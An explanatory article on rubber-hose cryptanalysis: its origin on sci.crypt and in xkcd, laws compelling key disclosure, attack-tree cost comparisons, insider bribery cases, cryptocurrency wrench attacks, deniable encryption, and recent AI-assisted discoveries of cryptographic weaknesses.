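# Rubber-hose cryptanalysis: why attackers go around the mathematics

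## What is rubber-hose cryptanalysis, and where does the phrase come from?

Rubber-hose cryptanalysis is security slang for obtaining a cryptographic key by force, threat or other pressure on someone who knows it. The name is a joke, because cryptanalysis ordinarily means breaking codes by technical work, most of it mathematical, and beating someone with a hose involves none. Security people also use the phrase for the rule of thumb that an attacker takes the easiest route to a secret, which is often through a person.

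The joke depends on how hard it is to break a cipher mathematically. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a readable message into an unreadable one. The procedure is usually public, but the key is secret. The key is a value that the sender feeds into the procedure and that the reader needs to reverse it. Anyone with the key can unscramble the message in a moment, but if the cipher has no flaw, an attacker without the key can only try one key after another until the result makes sense. Cryptographers call this a brute-force search.

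A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. On average, an attacker finds the right one after trying half of them, or 1.7 × 10^38. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second needs 1.7 × 10^26 seconds for that, or roughly 5 × 10^18 years. Even a machine a million times faster needs about five trillion years. In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a standard textbook, Schneier (1996) calculated that trying every key at a trillion keys a second would take over 10^19 years, which he put at a billion times the age of the universe.

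That figure holds only for a randomly chosen key and a cipher with no shortcut. A password that someone made up and can remember is usually far easier to guess than 128 random bits.

### A joke on sci.crypt

The earliest known use of the phrase comes from sci.crypt, a cryptography discussion group on Usenet, a message-board network older than the web. On 14 October 1990, in *Cryptography and the Law*, Wayner (1990) asked the group to imagine a 21st-century police officer who seizes a criminal's hard disk under a warrant and finds it encrypted. The owner won't give up the key and knows that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects him from having to incriminate himself. Wayner pointed out that police can dynamite a safe but can't force open a good cipher. He did not want cryptography banned, but he expected law enforcement to ask for a ban and thought cryptographers should have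 their answer ready.

Marcus Ranum replied on 16 October that a ban would be useless, because somebody plotting treason would not care about a misdemeanor charge for owning a cipher. He argued that prosecutors might struggle to prove even the misdemeanor, since a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message and used only once) looks exactly like noise. Even with a conviction, the state still couldn't read the plotter's message unless it resorted to "the rubber-hose technique of cryptanalysis". He explained that this meant beating the soles of someone's feet until the key was discovered, a process that "can take a surprisingly short time and is quite computationally ...".

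Cryptographers rate an attack by the data, processing time and memory it uses, and a beating requires almost none of these. Later retellings repeated the joke but left out the argument around it. Ranum was arguing against a ban on encryption, and he mentioned the hose as the one option police would have left after a ban failed, not as advice to computer users about their weakest point. Wayner fairly replied that drug runners would ignore the law, but ordinary people would obey it and lose their privacy.

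Interrogators in the United States were the first to use rubber hoses for beatings that left no bruises, according to a passage quoted in *A History of Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* on the security blog flyingpenguin. The passage draws on Darius Rejali's book *Torture and Democracy*.

The phrase then spread through reference works. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, repeats Ranum's line about the computation required without naming him, and widens the term to any method of coercion. Schneier's textbook lists it as the seventh and last type of cryptanalytic attack, after more technical ones. He includes threats, blackmail and torture, and also mentions bribery, which he calls the "purchase-key attack". He describes all of these as "often the best way to break an algorithm". Strictly speaking, they leave the algorithm intact, so its other users are as safe as before.

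The phrase had appeared in a newspaper by February 2006. A Way with Words' *rubber-hose cryptoanalysis* records it in a Globe and Mail article about people whom the authorities question over software for evading internet censorship. Academic cryptographers used the phrase too. *Neuroscience meets cryptography* (Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) described such attacks as often the easiest way to defeat cryptography and offered a defence against them.

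### The Yastremskiy case

Schneier returned to the subject in his blog post *Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis* (27 October 2008). He wrote that cryptographers had long joked about beating keys out of people, and that it now seemed this might really have happened in Turkey.

The man was Maksym Yastremskiy, a Ukrainian whom US prosecutors accused of trading in stolen payment-card data. Turkish officials arrested him in July 2007 while he was on holiday there, according to the US Department of Justice. Investigators encountered disk encryption, and Turkish police then allegedly used violence to get the password.

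The evidence for that last step is weak. It comes from Christopher Soghoian's CNET report on remarks that Howard Cox, a Justice Department official, allegedly made in a closed meeting the week before. According to the excerpt in Consumerist's *Did Turkish Police Beat Information Out Of A Suspect* (2008), Cox joked about leaving a stubborn suspect alone with Turkish police for a week. Nobody recorded his exact words. Soghoian spoke to four people, none of whom he named, and all four took the joke to imply physical coercion. Cox also shared the password with his audience, which shows that investigators had it but not how they got it.

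So the case rests on how four anonymous people understood a joke, and nothing in the excerpt suggests that Cox witnessed the interrogation. One reader of Schneier's blog suggested that perhaps it was just a joke, of a kind police officers do make, and Schneier himself wrote "might". The story is plausible, but it is weak evidence that anyone used the method here, let alone that it works.

Yastremskiy received a 30-year sentence in Turkey for break-ins at 12 Turkish banks. People often link the case to the huge theft of card data from TJX, the retailer that owns TJ Maxx, but SC Media's *TJX hacker gets 30-year prison sentence* explains that the conviction had nothing to do with TJX. The TJX theft offers a better-documented lesson, that attackers can get around encryption without violence. The company told US regulators that the intruder apparently had its encryption key. *TJX Intruder Had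 Retailer's Encryption Key* (2007) adds that he may not have needed it, because he was taking card data during the approval process, before it was encrypted.

### The five-dollar wrench

Most people now meet the idea through *Security*, a two-panel cartoon dated 2 February 2009 and number 538 in Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd. In the first panel, labelled as a crypto nerd's imagination, two stick figures plan to build a million-dollar computing cluster to crack an encrypted laptop. They give up when one finds that it uses 4096-bit RSA, an encryption method with a very long key. In the second panel, labelled "What would actually happen", one hands the other a $5 wrench and tells him to drug the laptop's owner and hit him with it until he gives up the password.

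Four days later, Schneier linked to the strip in *xkcd on Cryptanalysis* (2009) as a good illustration of the gap between theoretical and practical cryptanalysis.

Munroe adds a third joke in the hover text to xkcd's *Security*, which appears when the reader rests the cursor on the picture: "Actual actual reality: nobody cares about his secrets." (He also doubts that anyone could find that wrench for $5.) People who cite the cartoon tend to leave this out. In the second panel, the nerd has the method wrong, since he has prepared for a supercomputer and should have prepared for a thug, but the hover text adds that nobody has a motive to attack him at all. He has the wrong threat model, meaning his account of who might attack him, what they want and how much they would spend on it. Even a $5 attack doesn't happen if the prize is worth less than the trouble and the risk of prison. Schneier's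 textbook makes the same point: data is probably safe if breaking the protection costs more than the data is worth. The hover text is accurate for most laptops, but not for one that holds the keys to a fortune or to something a government badly wants.

### Other ways around the cipher

Coercion is one of several ways to get around encryption without breaking the mathematics. They differ mainly in what the keyholder knows and wants, so a precaution against one may do nothing against another.

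"Black-bag" cryptanalysis, named after the burglar's bag of tools, means copying a key without the keyholder's knowledge. Methods range from reading a password on a slip of paper in a desk drawer to installing hidden software that records typing. FBI agents used a keystroke recorder, under a warrant, in the American case *United States v. Scarfo*. Half an hour before his rubber-hose post, Ranum had suggested in the same thread that a clever officer could plant a tiny camera and watch the suspect's fingers.

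An attacker can bribe a keyholder, who then cooperates willingly and has every reason to keep quiet about it, or deceive one into cooperating by mistake. Newser's *After $243M Crypto Heist, a Crucial Mistake* (2025) summarises a case of deception in which a group of young criminals talked a Washington resident out of $243 million in cryptocurrency by persuading him that he was protecting it. An analyst can compare these routes by drawing an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative routes and required steps, each with a cost.

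The state can also apply pressure openly, through the courts. Jailing someone for withholding a password would count as rubber-hose cryptanalysis under the Jargon File's broad definition, but it deserves separate treatment because the law sets in advance how much pressure the state may use.

### When the law demands the key

In Britain, section 49 in Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) lets the authorities serve a notice demanding disclosure from a person who they reasonably believe holds the key to material that they have lawfully obtained or are likely to obtain. The demand must be proportionate, and it must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the country's economic well-being, or for a public authority to carry out its statutory functions. There must also be no other reasonably practicable way to get the material in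 readable form. When several people in a company hold the key, the notice normally goes to a senior officer rather than a junior employee, unless that would defeat its purpose.

Section 53 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* makes it a crime to knowingly disobey a notice to disclose a key. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five in cases that involve national security or child indecency. A person who once had the key is presumed to still have it. A defendant who says he has forgotten the password need only produce enough evidence to put the matter in doubt, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he still had the key.

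The safeguards have had some effect. In 2016 the National Crime Agency tried to use a civil case brought by Lauri Love, an alleged hacker whom the United States wanted to extradite, to make him decrypt his devices. The judge refused and, Fortune (2016) reported, told the agency to use the procedure Parliament had set out in RIPA.

The United States has no equivalent statute, so courts work from general powers and the Fifth Amendment. The case of Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer under investigation for child sexual abuse images, showed how far those powers extend. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit recounts the facts in *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer* (2020). Forensic analysts worked out the password to his computer but could not get into two external hard drives. In August 2015 a magistrate judge ordered Rawls to decrypt them. He entered several wrong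 passwords and said he had forgotten the right ones. The trial court did not believe him, held him in civil contempt and jailed him on 30 September 2015, to be held until he complied.

Rawls's Fifth Amendment claim failed because of an exception called the "foregone conclusion" doctrine. Handing something over can count as testimony because you are admitting that it exists and that you control it. But if the government already knows both facts, the admission gives it nothing new. The Congressional Research Service's *Catch Me If You Scan* explains the doctrine using the case it comes from, *Fisher v. United States*, a dispute over tax papers. Investigators already knew about Rawls's files, partly from his sister, who had seen them. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2018.

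Rawls was freed because the Third Circuit ruled on 6 February 2020, by two votes to one, that a federal law on uncooperative witnesses limits this kind of detention to 18 months. By then he had been confined for more than four years without a criminal charge, and the drives were still locked.

Rawls's position fits Ranum's 1990 argument fairly well. One of the judges noted that the likely charges carried a minimum of 15 years. A suspect who weighs that against 18 months for contempt has a reason to stay silent, and the same reasoning applies to Britain's two-year maximum. Torture has no such limit, but a legal system that respects its own limits has to accept that some keyholders will serve the penalty rather than give up the key.

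American law is unsettled on when a court may demand a password. The supreme courts of Pennsylvania and Utah have upheld the right to refuse, while New Jersey's has ruled that a defendant must disclose the password if the state can show he knows it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, described this split after the Utah decision. The law on fingerprints and faces is also unsettled. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *Payne* that pressing a suspect's finger to his phone takes no mental effort and so is not testimony, as the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* recounts. Other courts disagree, and the Supreme Court had not resolved the question when the law-review essay *Opening Pandora's Phone* came out in March 2025.

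Giving the wrong code on purpose carries its own legal risk. In January 2025, border officers at Atlanta's airport asked Samuel Tunick for his phone passcode. The government alleges that he gave them a "duress" PIN, which erases the phone when entered. Remillard (2026), in *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN case*, quotes the government's account of the screen going blank and the phone seeming to restart. Prosecutors charged Tunick under a law against destroying property to prevent its seizure. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) describes the case as probably the first of its kind in America. Tunick is fighting the charge, and his lawyers say the seizure was unlawful. Deniable encryption, which aims to stop an attacker from proving that a further hidden message or key exists, would at least leave prosecutors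 less evidence than a duress PIN, which destroys data in front of the person demanding it.

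## When is the person a cheaper target than the cipher?

An attack tree can show whether the cipher, the building or the person is the cheapest target for someone who wants a key. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top of the diagram. Below it are the ways to do that, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and below each of those are the ways to achieve it.

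Once the analyst has priced every item at the bottom, two rules set the prices of the groups above. If the items in a group are alternatives, the attacker needs only one, so the group costs as much as its cheapest member (min(a, b)). If the attacker must complete all of them, the group costs their sum (a + b). To overhear the combination, for example, an attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud, so the two prices are added.

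### A worked example

Suppose a company keeps the key to an encrypted archive, and an attacker can burgle the office, bribe an employee who has the key, or coerce that employee. All figures here are invented. Getting into the building costs $15,000 and finding a written copy of the key costs another $10,000, so the outlay for burglary is $25,000. Because the attacker fears prison, they count being caught as a $500,000 loss. The expected cost of each route is its outlay plus the chance of being caught times $500,000.

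| Route | Outlay | Chance of being caught | Total cost | Total cost with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | $25,000 | 0.05 | $50,000 | $175,000 |
| Bribery | $60,000 | 0.10 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Coercion | $10,000 | 0.30 | $160,000 | $160,000 |

Coercion needs the least money up front but ends up as the most expensive way around the cipher, because it is the most likely to end in arrest. Burglary is the cheapest overall, so anyone who values the archive at more than $50,000 has a reason to try it. A longer key doesn't help, because guessing the key is already by far the most expensive attack. Schneier similarly compared doubling the length of the RSA key in PGP, an email encryption program, to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy would run into it.

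Now the company installs an alarm, which raises the burglar's chance of being caught to 0.3. Burglary now costs the attacker $125,000 more, but he can switch to bribery, so the cost of the cheapest attack rises by only $60,000. A better alarm would not raise it further. Schneier's safe has the same problem. The cheapest attack on it that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If better pay raises the price of that bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the cost of hiring thugs to threaten him.

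The answer also depends on who is attacking. A secret police force working in its own country does not fear arrest, so coercion costs it only the $10,000 outlay and becomes the cheapest route. With these figures, coercion is cheapest for anyone who puts the penalty at less than $60,000. This probably helps explain why the stories behind the phrase, from Ranum's joke to the Yastremskiy case, are about police.

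The calculation is only as reliable as the attack tree. This tree leaves out the chance that an attempt fails, although Schneier notes that an analyst can add a probability of success to each item. He also warns that the analyst may have missed an attack, and the missed attack may be the cheapest.

### Fraud at the cash machine

The classic evidence that attackers behave this way comes from British banks. In 1992 hundreds of customers went to court over cash-machine withdrawals they said they had never made, and their side hired Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, as an expert. (*Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, a later talk (Anderson, 2015), gives the figures as 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million.) He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature.

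Anderson (1993) concluded in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that the designers of cash machine systems had prepared for the wrong attacker. They had worried about codebreaking and other technical attacks, but most of the frauds came from mistakes in building the systems and from bad management. A clerk at one bank issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts that showed the full account number, and made their own cards. Another bank had kept thefts down by requiring two members of staff to control unissued cards and PINs. It dropped the requirement to save money, and losses rose tenfold.

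Anderson also listed the technical weaknesses that most worried makers of encryption equipment. Only two cases on the list had led to losses, and he thought both could just as well count as blunders.

The banks relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key. Researchers at a Canadian bank had estimated that finding a key shared between banks would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time. A thief who found one could have read every PIN that the bank sent or received over the network. Organised crime could easily have afforded this, but Anderson reported no loss from such an attack. Thieves left the cipher alone even though it was breakable, because using a dropped receipt was much cheaper.

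Anderson's evidence has weaknesses because he was working for one side in a lawsuit, collected cases rather than drawing a random sample, and gave no count of frauds by type that would let readers check the word "most". His cases mainly involve carelessness and petty theft by staff, so they are good evidence that attackers go around the mathematics but provide little evidence about the use of force.

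### Insiders who sold what they could reach

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was short of money, sold keys to the Soviets. In October 1967 he walked into their embassy in Washington and offered to spy. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he brought a list of the next month's settings for the KL-47, a Navy cipher machine, and left with a few thousand dollars. The following January he delivered a key list for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board, and the Soviets sent experts to examine what was on the ship. This is a joint attack in Schneier's sense, because the machine and the keys were each far more useful with the other.

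Walker spied for about 18 years. He recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, paid him about $1 million in all, according to FBI Studies (2015). The FBI estimated that he compromised at least a million classified messages, according to the public radio station WRVO (2014), citing Reuters, so the KGB paid at most about a dollar per message.

American counterintelligence learned about him only because his ex-wife, Barbara, turned him in. The agent who interviewed her thought her story needed no follow-up, and it sat in a file until a supervisor noticed it during a routine check.

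The value of the keys is less certain. Walker later claimed that he had supplied mostly old key lists and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. USNI News comments that few people probably believe him. But even old lists would have been useful if the Soviets had recorded the messages when the Navy sent them. The case shows that a service with very good codebreakers was happy to buy keys from a man who offered them, and that he took most of the risk. We can't infer from it what breaking the ciphers would have cost instead.

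Criminals sought out insiders at Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025, Coinbase (2025) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that someone had paid several of its support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. The breach began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. The workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, as Molly White notes in her newsletter, so a bribe worth several years' pay would still have been cheap. Coinbase first estimated its own costs at $180 million to $400 million.

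The bribed support staff had access to customer records but not to keys. According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the records could include names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) reports that the criminals wanted a list of customers they could contact while posing as Coinbase and trick into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet, but it refused to pay.

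In this attack, the thieves had to bribe staff and then deceive each customer separately. Almost all of this account comes from Coinbase, which had an interest in stressing what the thieves failed to get. Its filing does not give the size of the bribes.

### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

Cryptocurrency provides the closest thing to a real test of rubber-hose cryptanalysis. Anyone with the private key to a wallet can move the money in it within minutes, and many owners keep the key themselves, with no bank to stop the payment. People in the industry call using violence or threats to rob these owners a "wrench attack", after an xkcd cartoon.

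In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first full academic study of these attacks. They started from a list of press reports kept by Jameson Lopp, a cryptocurrency expert, and added a few from an online forum. This gave them 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023 that met their definition. They also interviewed 10 people, who described 11 more. They searched about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums and found no reports of attacks.

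The attackers succeeded in 70 of the 105 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six was unclear. Burglary was the most common form, with 38 cases, followed by kidnapping with 24 and robbery with 23. In 66 cases the attackers demanded the currency itself, which gets around the cipher by making the owner use the key for them. They demanded a key, a password or the device that stored it in only 30 cases, so fewer than a third of these crimes fit the strict definition of rubber-hose cryptanalysis.

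Ordekian and colleagues give two reasons why criminals choose force. Some find it easier than a sophisticated cyberattack. It is also hard to make a rich person send a huge bank transfer, whereas cryptocurrency has no limit on a single payment. Some victims had advanced security experience, but it didn't protect them. In *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), a later post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, the researchers mention the kidnapping of a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for keeping keys safe.

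Attack counts have risen since the study. The blockchain security company CertiK counts 41 attacks in 2024 and 72 in 2025 in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. Its *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counts 52 in the first half of 2026, a third more than in the same months of 2025. All of the increase came in the first quarter, which had 35 attacks, up from 22 a year earlier. The second quarter had 17 in both years.

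Europe accounted for 39 of the 52 wrench attacks, according to The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52* (2026). CertiK (2026) reports that home invasions rose from one to 20.

These counts are uncertain. BeInCrypto's *Crypto Wrench Attacks Could Reach Record High in 2026, CertiK Projects* (2026) quotes monthly figures from an earlier CertiK report that add up to 28 attacks for January to March, but by July CertiK had raised that total to 35. Many attacks go unreported because victims fear another attack or doubt that the police can help. CertiK attributes the low February figure to big police operations in Europe in late January. That would fit the idea that attackers take the risk of arrest into account, but five attacks in February against ten in March are too few to prove it.

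The money involved has also grown, from $10.5 million in the first half of 2025 to $124.1 million in the first half of 2026, but both totals include ransoms that attackers demanded and may never have received. For comparison, Ordekian and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves took $3.8 billion from cryptocurrency users and companies in 2022. The years differ, and nobody knows how much violence goes unreported, but force seems to account for a small part of cryptocurrency theft even though the conditions for it are nearly ideal.

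### Where the rule stops working

These cases are not a fair sample of attacks, because all of them were discovered and made public. A kidnapping leaves a victim and often a police file, while a successful codebreaker leaves no trace and has every reason to keep quiet. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares Walker's spying with Ultra, Britain's reading of German ciphers in the Second World War, and points out that in both cases the people sending the messages did not know they were being read. A list of known cases will therefore undercount both broken ciphers and discreet bribery.

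Ciphers still matter, since attackers often turn to people because strong ciphers have blocked an easier attack. If the US Navy had sent its messages unencrypted, the KGB could have read them without paying a million dollars for the keys.

Coercion also alerts the victim, who can change the key or warn others once the attacker has gone. For an intelligence service, that may ruin the operation. Boris Solomatin, the KGB officer who took Walker on, said that Moscow gave even its allies very little of the material, to avoid exposing him. If the KGB had beaten a key list out of a naval officer, it could have read the traffic only until the Navy noticed and changed the keys. And the attacker has to reach the victim, physically or through a court with power over him, while a codebreaker can work on an intercepted message from another continent.

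The biggest limit is scale. In the invented example, coercing one person costs an attacker with no fear of arrest $10,000. Coercing a million people would cost $10 billion, and the news would get out long before the end. Copying a million unencrypted messages from a cable costs hardly more than copying one. That is why encryption still defeats mass surveillance of what people write, even though it may not save a single person whom a government is determined to question. (It doesn't necessarily hide who is writing to whom.)

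The exception is a person with access to many people's secrets, because bribing someone in that position scales very well. Walker's key lists could be used to decrypt the messages of a large part of the Navy, and a small group of support workers could look up tens of thousands of Coinbase customers.

### When the mathematics becomes the cheaper route

Schneier warned that the costs in an attack tree change over time as attacks become easier. In 2026, AI systems began to lower the cost of attacking the cipher itself, which people had treated as infeasible.

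*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and proposed as an American standard. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, and the computing cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the key strength, which is measured in bits, so it cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for instance, divides that work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

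HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's data. Even if it had been deployed, the danger would have been forgery, because a signature scheme proves who sent a message and does not hide its contents.

The next findings concerned 1024-bit RSA, which people had actually used. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in it within weeks. Digg reported this in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). One gets past older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring keys in bulk, which means splitting the large number in each public key into the two primes that reveal the private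 key. Attackers can't use coercion to get many keys at once. Both findings concern an outdated key length, and neither breaks the 2048-bit keys that replaced it. In 1999 Schneier had used the choice between 1024 and 2048 bits as his example of a decision that hardly mattered. He was right about the attackers of the time, but the longer key has turned out to be worth having.

The most serious finding has the fewest public details. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are keeping the methods secret. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity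 agency had confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

Neither the agency nor the companies see an immediate threat to the public. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses also do not break RSA-2048, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit summarised in December.

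Nobody can yet tell from this how much an attack would cost or which systems it would threaten. But an attacker would pay far more for a working break than for one person's key, because a break could be used silently, from a distance, and again on other people's messages. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Switching protects future messages, but not those an eavesdropper has already recorded under an older cipher.

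## Can a system be built so that coercing someone gains little?

Designers have tried to make coercion less useful by letting the keyholder hand over a false key, by giving them a password they can't put into words, and by splitting the key among several people.

### Handing over a false key

Ordinary encryption helps a coercer because they can check whether the key they are given is real. Suppose Eve has recorded an encrypted message from Alice and forces Alice to reveal the key. Eve can decrypt the message with that key and see whether the result makes sense. In *Deniable Encryption*, Canetti, Dwork and colleagues (1997) asked whether Alice could lie and still pass this check.

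With a one-time pad, Alice can give Eve a false key that decrypts to a different message. The pad combines each bit of the message with a bit of the key, giving 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, Eve records 1101. When Eve demands the key, Alice can give her 1100, which decrypts the recording to 0001. Alice can make up a false key for any message of the same length. However, the pad has to be as long as all the messages she ever sends combined, which is usually impractical.

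Canetti and colleagues also found a method for public-key encryption, where Alice and the receiver share no secret beforehand. It uses special strings of bits that look random to everyone except the receiver. For each bit of her message, Alice sends a row of n strings. An even number of special strings in the row means 0 and an odd number means 1. If Eve demands an explanation, Alice claims that one of the special strings was random, which flips the bit. The lie slightly distorts the statistics, which gives Eve a chance of at most 4/n of detecting it. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, Alice needs 4,000 strings for each bit of her message.

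The method doesn't help if Eve reaches Alice before she sends the message and dictates its contents, or if Eve can search the memory of Alice's computer. It also protects only against coercion of the sender. *Fully Bideniable Interactive Encryption* (Canetti, Park and Poburinnaya, 2018) deals with an attacker who coerces both the sender and the receiver.

With stored files, a simpler trick is to encrypt several texts under different keys, keep them together and reveal only a harmless one. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, built a file system called Rubberhose on this idea. According to the *rubberhose README*, it first fills the disk with random characters, which look the same as encrypted data. In *Speaking of rubber hoses*, Assange (1997) gave the example of a user who hands over a "duress" key that opens love letters from an affair, while the launch codes for Russian missiles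 stay hidden in blocks that look like free space. Anyone who copies new files onto the disk with only the duress key will overwrite those blocks.

The disk-encryption programs TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt offer a similar feature, a hidden volume inside the free space of an ordinary encrypted one. Other software can reveal the hidden volume by leaving traces of its files elsewhere on the computer. The ordinary volume, which serves as a decoy, also looks odd if nobody has used it for a year.

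*Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (Ahmad, Rass and Seyedi, 2026) extends the idea to computation by hiding one real calculation and several decoys in the pixels of an image that a cloud service processes. Under pressure, the user reveals a decoy, and its result passes verification. The cloud provider still knows that it is running some calculation.

### The bargaining problem

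When a system lets people hide a second key, someone who has given up every key can't prove that none remain, even if they never hid anything. An attacker who can't tell whether anything is left will keep going as long as the chance of a hidden secret, multiplied by its value, exceeds the cost of continuing. If the secret would be worth $1 million and another day costs the attacker $5,000, a suspicion of just over 0.5% is enough to continue.

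The economist Roger Koppl argued in 2005 that torture extracts information only if the interrogators can recognise the truth and credibly promise to stop once they hear it, according to the blog post *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009). An ordinary disk password nearly meets both conditions, because interrogators can test it and have little reason to continue once it works. Deniable encryption removes both conditions, which may protect the data but could be terrible for the person being coerced.

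Ray Dillinger, commenting on Schneier's blog post *Subconscious Keys* (2015), imagined a woman whom the authorities suspect of carrying stolen missile-factory blueprints. She gives them a password that opens a file of love letters. They let her go if she used a common encryption program, but if her program is known to support duress keys, the letters prove nothing and she stays in custody, whether or not she is a spy. Dillinger concluded that nobody has a reason to use such a program.

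Assange (1998) had already replied to this objection in *Deniable Cryptography*. Alice also knows that she can never prove she has given up her last key. Since talking won't end her ordeal, she has little reason to talk, and she should reveal nothing or slowly give up the least important keys. The attackers can work this out too, so they should expect to get very little from her. Rubberhose allowed 16 hidden portions by default, and Assange thought that "I can't recall" starts to sound plausible with more than about four passphrases.

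He admitted that this protects the data better than it protects Alice, but he thought a group might still want it. Each member would like to keep the option of betraying the others to save themselves, but wants nobody else to have it. He argued that they will all vote for the system as long as no member is sure of being the one the attackers catch.

A later economic model supports part of Assange's reasoning. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) describes an interrogator who doesn't know whether a suspect has any information and who, other things being equal, would rather use less torture. The interrogator can't credibly promise to stop after a confession, because a suspect who has talked probably knows more. He also can't credibly threaten to continue indefinitely, because each silent round makes it more likely that the suspect knows nothing. Both problems encourage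 an informed suspect to stay silent. The number of rounds has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how valuable the information is. If the interrogator can reconsider at any moment, the rounds become very short and the threat loses nearly all its value.

This result applies to interrogators who weigh whether continuing is worthwhile. It does not protect someone whose attacker loses almost nothing by continuing or has never heard of the argument. The model also fits Rubberhose better than an ordinary disk, where one password opens everything and leaves the attacker little more to demand.

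Deniability probably works best against an opponent who has to prove something. *Rubber-hose resistance?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, distinguishes adversaries who will let you go if they can't show that you are cheating from those who make you show that you aren't. A criminal court is usually closer to the first kind, but border officers can simply refuse to let a foreigner in.

Elections are an easier case than encrypted disks because the coercer wants one known act by a fixed date, whereas someone demanding the contents of a disk doesn't know how many secrets it holds and has no deadline. Researchers on electronic voting call a system coercion-resistant if a voter can defy a coercer's instructions and the coercer can't tell whether the voter obeyed, as *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) explains.

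### A password the holder cannot say

Bojinov and colleagues tried to give people a password without letting them know what it was. They relied on implicit learning, which is how people learn to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Volunteers recruited online played a game similar to Guitar Hero, in which circles fall down six columns and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. During a training session of 30 to 45 minutes, most of the circles followed a hidden sequence of 30 keystrokes that the game kept repeating. To log in later, the player spends five or six minutes on a version that mixes the trained sequence with two unfamiliar ones, and the system checks whether they do better on the trained one.

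On average, people did better on the sequence they had been trained on. In the first experiment, 35 people hit 79.2% of the circles in the trained sequence and 70.6% in the others, but the difference was statistically clear for only 25 of them individually. It was clear for 15 of 32 people a week after training, and for 49 of 80 people in a separate group who took a test twice as long after two weeks. An authentication system that required a clear difference would have rejected 53% of legitimate users in the one-week test and 39% in the two-week test.

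The volunteers weren't completely unaware of the sequence either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 35 volunteers rated the familiarity of the trained sequence at 6.5 and that of new ones at 5.15. The researchers inferred from this small gap that nobody could recall all 30 keystrokes, but they did not report asking anyone to try.

Another experiment tested whether an attacker could extract the sequence piece by piece. In it, 34 other people played a version of the game containing all 150 possible three-key fragments. They scored 73.9% on fragments from their own sequence and 73.2% on the rest, which is no reliable difference. Later experiments found that the knowledge does show up in fragments of about five keys, but an attacker would have far more of those to try.

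There are over 240 billion possible sequences, equivalent to a random key of about 38 bits. That is enough when each guess takes five minutes at a guarded door. An attacker who captured 100 users and tested each one non-stop for a year would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of finding a sequence. But a machine that tries a trillion keys a second could try them all in a quarter of a second, so the sequence would be useless as the key to an encrypted disk. The login system also has to store a copy of the sequence, which gives the attacker another target.

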